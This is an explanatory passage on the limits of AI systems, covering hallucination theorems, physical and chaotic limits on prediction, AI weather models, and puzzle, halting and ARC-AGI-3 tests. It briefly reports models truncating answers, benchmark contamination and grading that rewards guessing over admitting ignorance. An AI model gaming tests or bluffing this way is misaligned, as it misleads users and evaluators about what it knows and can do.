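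Xu and colleagues also list real problems that are hard for language models. One is deciding which statements are true in arithmetic with addition and order but no multiplication. Every algorithm that solves this problem needs doubly exponential time in the worst case, so no polynomial-time model can always be right. This limit does not depend on any unproven conjecture. They concede that their general theorem does not apply to models that get outside information about *f*, for instance from a database, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

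### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal proof but deny that it explains the errors people see. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question numbered above 20 is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users will see an error only about once in a million questions.

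Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training method can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are and however often each question comes up. The training data must be correct and plentiful, and later questions must come from the same source. Their method memorises question-answer pairs and returns a blank for any other question. With enough data, it has already stored nearly every question that comes up.

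The method can require an impossible amount of data. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters made from 26 letters and a space, and the data needed in the worst case grows with this number. Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend the method. They use it to show that when hallucinations are common, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. Their guarantee also covers only questions that arrive at random, so it does not protect against an attacker who deliberately looks for the remaining errors.

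### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, gives a statistical proof that is more informative about real systems. It concerns base models, which are language models that have only been pretrained to match the statistics of a large body of text. The proof shows that a base model will get some facts wrong even if everything in that text is true.

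The clearest case is a fact that follows no pattern, such as a birthday. A training text might contain ten statements about birthdays: four about Ana, three about Ben, and one each about Carla, Dev and Eun. One way to estimate the chance that the next such statement will be about someone new is to remove each of the ten in turn and check whether the other nine mention the same person. They do not in three of the ten cases, those of Carla, Dev and Eun, so a good estimate is 30%. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed.

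If a base model matches the statistics of its text, about 30% of the birthdays it states will be for people it has no information about. It can only guess those dates, and 364 guesses out of 365 will be wrong, so its error rate on birthdays should be close to 30%.

The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training statements whose question appears only once, *m* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), and *N* is the number of training statements. Ten statements are far too few for the bound to guarantee anything. But if *s* is 20%, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% minus δ for a million statements and 18.9% minus δ for a billion.

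The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. For all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/*m*, taken together, δ is the difference between how often the model produces one of them and how often one occurs in the kind of text it learned from. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's fit to the text. An earlier version of the theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, did not cover questions from a user or the answer "I don't know".

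The bound does not apply to facts that a model can work out from a pattern, and it hardly matters for facts that the text repeats often, such as Einstein's birthday.

### Abstaining and looking things up

Kalai and colleagues think that finished products can avoid hallucinating. They describe a system that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, outputs "I don't know" for everything else, and so never makes a false statement. By their theorem it must be badly calibrated, but only in the sense that it no longer matches the statistics of its training text. Developers can aim for this in the training that follows pretraining.

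"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucinations largely to how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular tests it examines give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always scores higher on average than abstaining. A random guess at a birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. The paper proposes stating a confidence level *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and an answer that has a probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9.

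Search helps with rare facts, since a model with access to a register of births does not need to have seen a date in training. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but warn that the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Search does little for errors of calculation. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

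A model that abstains when asked for a birthday it doesn't know gives up almost no correct answers, because a guess would nearly always be wrong. It gives up more correct answers as the required accuracy rises. A model that answers whenever it is more than 90% confident will still make mistakes. To rule them out, it would have to abstain whenever there was any chance of error, and Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem shows that it would then leave unanswered some questions that the people who trust it can answer.

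## Physical law and the limits of prediction

Tools and extra memory can get a language model past the limits of a single pass. But every computer also uses energy and takes up space, and it depends on measurements for what it learns about the world. Genewein and colleagues include these constraints in a table of limits that would apply even to a superintelligence:

| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
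|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | How fast signals travel, how much energy computing takes, how fast matter can compute and how much information fits in a given space |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather, unless someone can simulate them precisely enough |
| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter are possible with finite energy, and how quickly anyone can build them |
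| Incomplete knowledge | Prediction and control, because measurements have finite precision |
| Complexity | Problems whose worst cases take too long |
| Logic | Undecidable problems and unprovable statements |

Whether any of these limits rules out a particular feat, such as curing ageing, depends on how far away the limit is and whether the task would reach it.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

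In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit of information:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of the other three input combinations. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that a processor may discard up to one bit per gate every clock cycle.

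*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy for one 16-bit floating-point operation at about 150 femtojoules, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Nvidia's B200, a common AI chip, uses nearly three times as much per operation when the rest of the chip is included. The 150-femtojoule figure is about 50 million times the minimum for erasing one bit, but an operation that replaces two 16-bit numbers with one erases at least 16 bits, so the gap is at most about 3 million. If the circuit erases 1,000 bits along the way, the gap is about 50,000.

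Energy efficiency doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*. At that pace, which has since slowed, chips would close these last two gaps in roughly 35 and 25 years. Progress may stall much earlier for other reasons, such as the energy needed to move data. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, four times as much as the arithmetic, and fetching one from memory takes about 5,000. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates that the present type of chip can become only about 200 times more efficient.

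Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so a computer could in principle avoid it by never discarding information. For example, a gate that takes in two bits, *a* and *b*, and outputs *a* along with whether the two differ is reversible, because both inputs can be worked out from the outputs. Nobody has yet built a competitive processor from such gates. Cooling the chip does not reduce the total energy needed, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves. At 3 K the minimum is 100 times lower than at 300 K, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move each joule of heat from the chip to a room at 300 K.

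The human brain is subject to the same physics as a computer and runs on about 20 watts, so Landauer's limit cannot rule out a machine that thinks as well as a person. It only limits how many such machines a given power supply could run.

### Speed and size

Hans Bremermann calculated in 1962 that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. The figure is the square of the speed of light divided by Planck's constant, and it assumes that all the matter's energy goes into computing. Today's chips are more than 30 orders of magnitude below this limit. The Bekenstein bound on stored information is also far beyond current hardware, at about 10⁴² bits for an object with the size and mass of a brain.

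The number of possibilities to search can grow exponentially with a problem's size and exceed even these limits. A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at Bremermann's limit, could perform about 10⁷⁵ operations a second. At one assignment per operation, it would still need more than 10²¹⁸ years to try every assignment for a 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables. A superintelligence, like a person, would need a better method than trying them all.

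The speed of light matters sooner. Light travels about 10 centimetres during one cycle of a 3-gigahertz processor, and a signal between opposite sides of the Earth takes at least 67 milliseconds along the surface. An AI system with parts that far apart cannot coordinate them any faster. But signal speed limits people much more tightly, because the fastest human nerve signals travel at only about 120 metres a second.

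### Chaos and the value of better measurements

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose a forecast starts with an error *e*₀ that doubles every *d* days. After *t* days the error is

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

and it reaches the largest tolerable error, *E*, after *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*₀) days.

For example, suppose the starting error is 0.1 °C, errors double every two days, and the forecast is useless once it is off by 3.2 °C. The error reaches that limit after five doublings, or ten days. Measurements ten times as precise reduce the starting error to 0.01 °C, which adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or about 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days. Forecasting a year further ahead would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as precise.

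A superintelligence might estimate the starting state better from the same instruments. This would be another way to reduce *e*₀, so each tenfold reduction would still add less than a week to the forecast.

The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than this formula suggests. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to the larger scales. Better measurements would then extend forecasts by less and less. If the first tenfold improvement added 6.6 days and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 13.2 days. Meteorologists call such a limit the "real" butterfly effect.

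The usual estimate is that a particular day's weather can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Newer simulations have given similar or slightly longer limits. In a 2019 simulation, cutting errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of today's level extended useful forecasts outside the tropics from about 10 days to about 15.

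### Have AI models broken the two-week limit?

AI weather models use about 40 years of past weather data to learn how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, then repeat that step to forecast further ahead. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* that these models have overtaken physics-based models on standard measures for forecasts of up to 15 days. The models' success also disproves an earlier claim that forecasting from data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records (cited in Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*). That estimate was for a method that looks for past days resembling today, and neural networks work differently.

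Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting state could lead to an accurate forecast far beyond two weeks. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and worked backwards from weather that had already happened:

1. Run GraphCast from the best available estimate of the atmosphere on a given date.
2. Compare the forecast with the recorded weather.
3. Calculate which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error, and make them.
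4. Repeat this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones.

For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted states reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. Vonich and Hakim also adjusted 61 forecasts over 32 days. These forecasts kept some skill until day 33 and met a common standard for practical usefulness until day 27.5. The results apply only to large weather systems because GraphCast's grid points are about 110 km apart at the equator.

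This method cannot forecast next month's weather, because it requires next month's weather as input. The adjusted states may also compensate for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim started another AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, from the same states, the error on day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, published in November 2026, Vonich and Hakim report a test that weakens their original interpretation. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. Over ten days this reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state. Changes equivalent to about 0.25% of GraphCast's parameters were enough for most of the gain. Very different corrections can therefore make a forecast fit once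 the actual weather is known, so a good fit does not show that the adjusted starting state was closer to the truth. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer limit.

They also used Pangu-Weather as a check, keeping a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. These changes alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. Some of the original improvement may therefore have come from correcting real errors in the estimated starting state, unless the two models share the same faults.

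AI weather models are chaotic, and small errors in GraphCast double about once a day. But *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they do not reproduce the especially rapid early growth of very small errors. Vonich and Hakim suggest that such errors may have little effect on large weather systems in the real atmosphere either. Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead attribute the models' behaviour to training data that leave out small, fast processes. If so, that behaviour is not evidence that the atmosphere lacks the butterfly effect.

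The two-week limit is therefore less certain than textbooks suggest, but no one has beaten it with forecasts of single days made in advance. Probability forecasts can be useful further ahead. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now rival physics-based ones in probability forecasts about a month ahead.

Averages are even easier to predict. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day two years from now, but June will almost certainly be warmer than January. Some AI models fail to reproduce even this seasonal pattern. When Lehmann and colleagues ran nine models for two simulated years, five produced values that grew without limit, Pangu-Weather settled into a state without seasons, and the other three stayed stable and kept the seasons.

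### Predicting people's lives

The best-known test of prediction in social science is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. They gave 160 research teams data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering a child's life from birth to age 9. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and the organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had kept secret.

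The score was *R*², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables, including the mother's education, did almost as well.

The teams used the methods of their time, so a better algorithm might have found more in the data. To find out what the data lacked, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and published their results in 2024. They divide the error of a prediction into two parts:

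expected error = irreducible error + learning error

Learning error comes from having too few examples or a poor method, and a better AI system could reduce it. Irreducible error comes from whatever the recorded variables do not determine, such as an accident after the last survey or a supportive neighbour whom no questionnaire covered. No algorithm can remove it without new information. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that researchers should expect unpredictability in many tasks of this kind, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

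Richer data do help predict some outcomes. In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues published life2vec, a transformer trained on Danish registers of health, work, income and addresses covering about six million people. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, with a correlation of about 0.41, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was at least 11% better than the other methods they tried. The correlation is not comparable with the *R*² values above, and health records contain more information about early death than a survey at age 9 contains about an eviction six years later.

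This is evidence against the idea that a superintelligence could foresee individual lives in detail. It doesn't show a weakness specific to machines, since there is no evidence that a social worker with the same files could do much better.

### Is human intelligence impossible to model?

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith draw a much stronger conclusion from the difficulty of predicting complex systems. In a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and again in their October 2026 essay *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they argue as follows:

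1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
2. Such systems keep changing and are non-ergodic, so data about their past do not represent their future.
3. Machine learning is guaranteed to work only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training data.
4. Mathematicians cannot write down adequate equations for such systems either.
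5. A computer can only run a mathematical model, so no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original amount, a loss of about 5% a round.

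If everyone starts with €100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about €13,150, because a few players become extremely rich. But a typical player, with 50 wins and 50 losses, has 52 cents left.

Yet this non-ergodic process is easy to model. A learner that recorded each player's wealth would find no stable pattern, but one that recorded the *ratio* between successive amounts would soon find that the ratio is always 1.5 or 0.6. It could then calculate the chance of any result after any number of rounds. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is simple and say that it does not generalise to real complex systems. But non-ergodicity alone does not make a system impossible to model, so they also have to show that human behaviour has no such stable regularities, or none that a machine could find.

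Step 3 also establishes less than Landgrebe and Smith need. Even without a guarantee, a learning system may succeed on new cases. Solomonoff's bound on prediction mistakes does not require a fixed distribution, and Genewein and colleagues point out that the theory of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, does not assume ergodicity. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that neither Solomonoff's predictor nor AIXI is computable.

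### Acting without a complete model

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is physical. Their opponents argue that a computer could simulate the brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this argument rests on an unproved conjecture about physics, and that nobody could measure the starting state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles. They add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict what happens in that brain's environment.

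The last point weakens Landgrebe and Smith's argument. A person's brain is not a complete predictive model of its environment either, but a perfect simulation of it would hold a conversation or learn a new job as well as that person does. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. If so, acting intelligently does not require a model of the whole system.

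Their evidence does not show that a machine has to copy the whole brain to *have* this ability. They point out that partial disturbances, such as intoxication, impair people's behaviour, but this shows only that some disturbances matter, not that every part of the brain is necessary. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to treat severe epilepsy, and some of these patients grow up to hold ordinary jobs. A machine also doesn't have to achieve an ability in the same way as an organism, just as aircraft fly without copying a bird's muscles.

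Leaving out fine detail can even improve predictions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared the official versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast the weather in time steps of different lengths. The version with one-hour steps represents fast changes better, and its small errors grow in a way closer to what physics predicts. But its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version with 24-hour steps. In a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, a network trained only on the slow variables, at coarse time steps, predicted them about seven times more accurately than a network trained on all the variables at fine steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the coarser models learn the average effect of the fast processes without taking on their rapid error growth.

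Evidence from the same field partly supports Landgrebe and Smith's worry about new situations. Beucler and colleagues report that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes that were absent from their training data. Sometimes a model avoids this problem by applying what it has learned from similar storms in other regions. How well AI systems handle new situations should therefore be measured case by case, and people handle them imperfectly too.

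### Experiments that take time

A faster thinker still has to wait for cells to divide and patients to recover. Suppose a research project takes ten years, of which a share *p* goes into thinking and the rest into experiments. If an AI system does the thinking *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* = 0.2, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only 1.25 times faster, so it still takes eight years. The first Covid-19 vaccines are an extreme case. Quicker design would have saved almost no time, because Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December.

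In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that economists should study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when other things stay the same. He listed several things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaos, human institutions and physical law. He wrote that even a very powerful AI could predict the motion of three bodies under gravity only slightly further ahead than people can today.

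He nevertheless expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, because he thought intelligence could find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by designing better experiments or replacing animal tests with tests on cells. By the formula above, research can go ten times faster only if AI speeds up the tasks that now take at least 90% of the time, including much of the experimental work. Amodei gave reasons to think this is possible, but he did not measure what share of research time AI could shorten.

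The Covid vaccines also show that waiting times can shrink. Vaccine development often used to take ten years or more. In 2020, companies and governments saved most of that time without new science, by overlapping the stages of testing and paying for factories in advance. Large trials also gave results quickly because the virus was spreading fast and the vaccines worked well. A weak effect takes longer to detect.

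Ageing is a harder case. None of the physical limits in Genewein and colleagues' table clearly rules out a treatment, but a direct test of whether a drug helps 50-year-olds live past 100 would take half a century. Researchers could finish sooner if they found a blood test that reliably predicted how long people will live, though they would have to check that it still worked in people who had taken the drug. Stored blood samples from people whose later lives doctors have already recorded could help them find such a test without waiting decades.

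## Controlled tests of the claimed limits

Researchers can test the claim that today's models cannot do a certain task by setting the task under fixed conditions and counting the mistakes. Such tests can show where a particular system fails, but it is often hard to tell why.

### Apple's puzzle experiment

The best-known test of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied reasoning models, which are language models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. They chose four puzzles because they could make each one harder in small steps without changing its rules:

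- **Tower of Hanoi:** move *n* discs to another peg, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
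- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

The main models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each made 25 attempts at every puzzle size and had to list all the moves without running code. A simulator checked the moves, and an attempt failed if any move was illegal.

As the puzzles grew, every model went from solving them often to almost never solving them. Claude solved nearly all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with five discs (31 moves) but almost none with eight (255 moves). DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disc puzzles but failed at nine discs. Near the point of failure, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

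A model that fails 25 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 11%, by the usual 95% standard. Even that rate would be useful for a puzzle whose solution a program can check, because the user could ask again until an answer passed.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Critics soon objected that the experiment partly measured how much a model can write. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, which gives these lengths:

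| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000 tokens, so they could not have solved puzzles with 13 discs or more. But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that this does not explain why they failed with eight. Lawsen accepts in the revised text that the failures begin well below the limit, and suggests that models cut long answers short. In one replication, a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that the attempts contain wrong moves long before the end. With ten discs, the first wrong move usually came around move 100. They have also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs.

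Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small. Marcus replies, as do Shojaee and colleagues, that a model may simply have memorised this well-known program, so its success is little evidence of reasoning. That is a fair point about the model on its own. But there is no reason to exclude code when testing what an AI system can do, because engineers routinely let models write and run it.

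The original experiment also counted models' answers to unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Lawsen correctly objected to this in a comment, though according to Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the comment was largely written by Claude Opus, began as a joke and contains mathematical errors. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and note that most models already fail with three pairs, which takes just 11 moves.

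Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of the answer no longer mattered, and the model still struggled with about eight discs or more. But in River Crossing it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are far fewer ways to succeed. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

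A sharp fall in accuracy can also come from a small, constant error rate per move. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it solves the five-disc puzzle in 73% of attempts, the eight-disc puzzle in 8% and the ten-disc puzzle in 0.003%. This is probably only part of the explanation for Apple's results, because Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 discs than with ten. If random slips are the problem, the standard engineering remedy is to repeat each step and compare the answers.

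### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this remedy to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not produce a long chain of thought first. It works as follows:

1. Give the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and ask for one move and the position that results.
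2. Discard any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers are more often wrong.
3. Repeat the request until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. Make that move and start again from the new position, without any record of the earlier steps.

MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Meyerson and colleagues derive the chance of a perfect run as

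(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*)

where *p* is the chance that a single answer is right, *k* is the required lead in votes and *s* is the number of steps. With *p* = 0.999 and no voting, the chance of getting through a million steps is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. A lead of two votes raises it to 35%, and a lead of three to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only a few more votes per step.

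This disproves the idea that errors must derail a language model on any sufficiently long task. The result is limited, though, because the researchers supplied the strategy, and ordinary software counted the votes and passed each new position to the next step. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution rather than insight, and they leave open how many important problems people or machines can break into such small steps.

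The formula also assumes that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If *p* is 0.4 at some step, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right answer from 40% to 23%. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in Checker Jumping, where OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no mistakes on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few.

They added a way to look ahead. When the model's answers for a move disagree, their system asks it to work out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before. The system then decides the disputed move by a vote among these longer answers. A mistake that looks plausible by itself may lead to an obvious contradiction a few moves later.

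| Checkers of each colour | Moves | o4-mini with voting only | o4-mini with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

A voting system can fail at a 195-move puzzle even though another has completed more than a million moves. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models fail on largely different steps, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the models rather than the puzzle, and that combining several models might help.

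### Predicting whether programs stop

Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, tested how well language models can tell whether a program halts. They used 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP 2025, a competition for program-checking tools. The models had to say whether each program stops on all inputs or runs forever on some input, or answer "unknown".

The competition punishes wrong answers heavily:

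| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "stops" | 2 |
| Correct "runs forever", with a valid proof | 1 |
| Correct "runs forever", without a valid proof | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "runs forever" | −16 |
| Wrong "stops" | −32 |

Under these rules, answering "stops" raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 94% likely to be right. Sultan and colleagues therefore compared ten answers from each model and recorded "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed.

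GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have placed them second and third in the competition, behind the specialised tool PROTON. The older GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, scored only 546, and without the comparison of ten answers its score fell to −5,145. The scores do not account for computing time or hardware. The competition allowed each tool 15 minutes on four processor cores, whereas the models had to generate many long answers on expensive hardware.

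The models were much worse at proving their answers. To prove that a program can run forever, a model had to describe a loop of states that the program could repeat endlessly, and a separate tool checked it. For example, a program might start with a number between −5 and 5 and get stuck once the number reaches 0. When GPT-5 correctly answered "runs forever", only 41% of its proofs were valid, so an engineer who needs a guarantee would still have to check most of these answers by other means. The models also did worse on longer programs, and many of their errors involved programs that run several processes at once.

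The good scores do not contradict Turing's theorem, and even a perfect score would not have, because the theorem concerns all possible programs. For any finite list of programs, a simple table could give every correct answer, so the models' mistakes are not evidence for the theorem either. The competition also accepts "unknown" and tolerates some errors. It has to leave out unsettled cases like the Collatz program, because its organisers can only score a program if they know the right answer.

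### Learning a game without instructions

In the tests above, the models already had the rules. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a system can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. The paper that introduces the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is a stricter definition than the median-human one.

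The games are turn-based, and the player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has to explore, work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. In the early version that *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes, each game had eight to ten levels, and each new level added something to learn. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the full test at more than 1,000 levels in over 150 games. People can solve all the games. The scoring also takes into account how many actions a player needs, because the organisers want to compare how efficiently people and machines learn (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

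The ARC Prize Foundation published these scores on games that it keeps off the public internet:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The last two rows are for the same model on the same day. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. It shows the model the current screen, passes on its actions and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the Standard harness treats all companies' models alike, while the Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the record of earlier play. A long game produces more information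 than a model can easily use at once, so a model with a poor record could lose a rule it had already discovered.

The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models, which is how the foundation uses it. The 99.9% may be closer to what a customer could achieve with the whole product, if OpenAI's features work equally well on tasks unlike these games. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

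Either figure shows how quickly a measured weakness can disappear. In April, someone could reasonably have cited a score of 0.5% as evidence that language models cannot learn unfamiliar tasks, but that evidence was out of date five months later.

### Faulty and contaminated benchmarks

High scores can also be misleading. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and it is contaminated if the tasks or their answers were in a model's training data. Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that AGI is impossible, claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that contamination, badly made tests and deliberate optimisation have inflated many of the scores people cite against their argument.

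Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in public software projects. The leading systems' reported scores were around 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests the models had seen them in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

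Contamination raises a model's score, but a test that rejects correct solutions lowers it. The 138 problems were 27.6% of the benchmark, so the flawed ones made up about 16% of it. If a model could pass the flawed problems only by having seen the answers, its maximum score without contamination would be about 84%. Scores near 80% would then be close to that maximum, unless contamination had raised them. The audit makes the scores hard to interpret, but it does not show that they were all too high.

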